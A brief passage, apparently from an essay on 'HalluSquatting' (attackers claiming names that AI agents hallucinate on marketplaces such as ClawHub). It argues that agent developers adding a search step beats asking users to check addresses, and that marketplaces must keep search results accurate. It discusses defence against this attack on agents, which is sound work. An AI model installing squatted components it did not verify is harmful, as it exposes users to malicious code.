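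The same reasoning applies to HalluSquatting. A handful of agent developers could each add a search step once, whereas millions of users would have to check every address. Marketplaces would still need to make sure those searches return the right results. ClawHub, for example, controls both its ranking and its identifiers, and an agent's developer can't correct either from outside.
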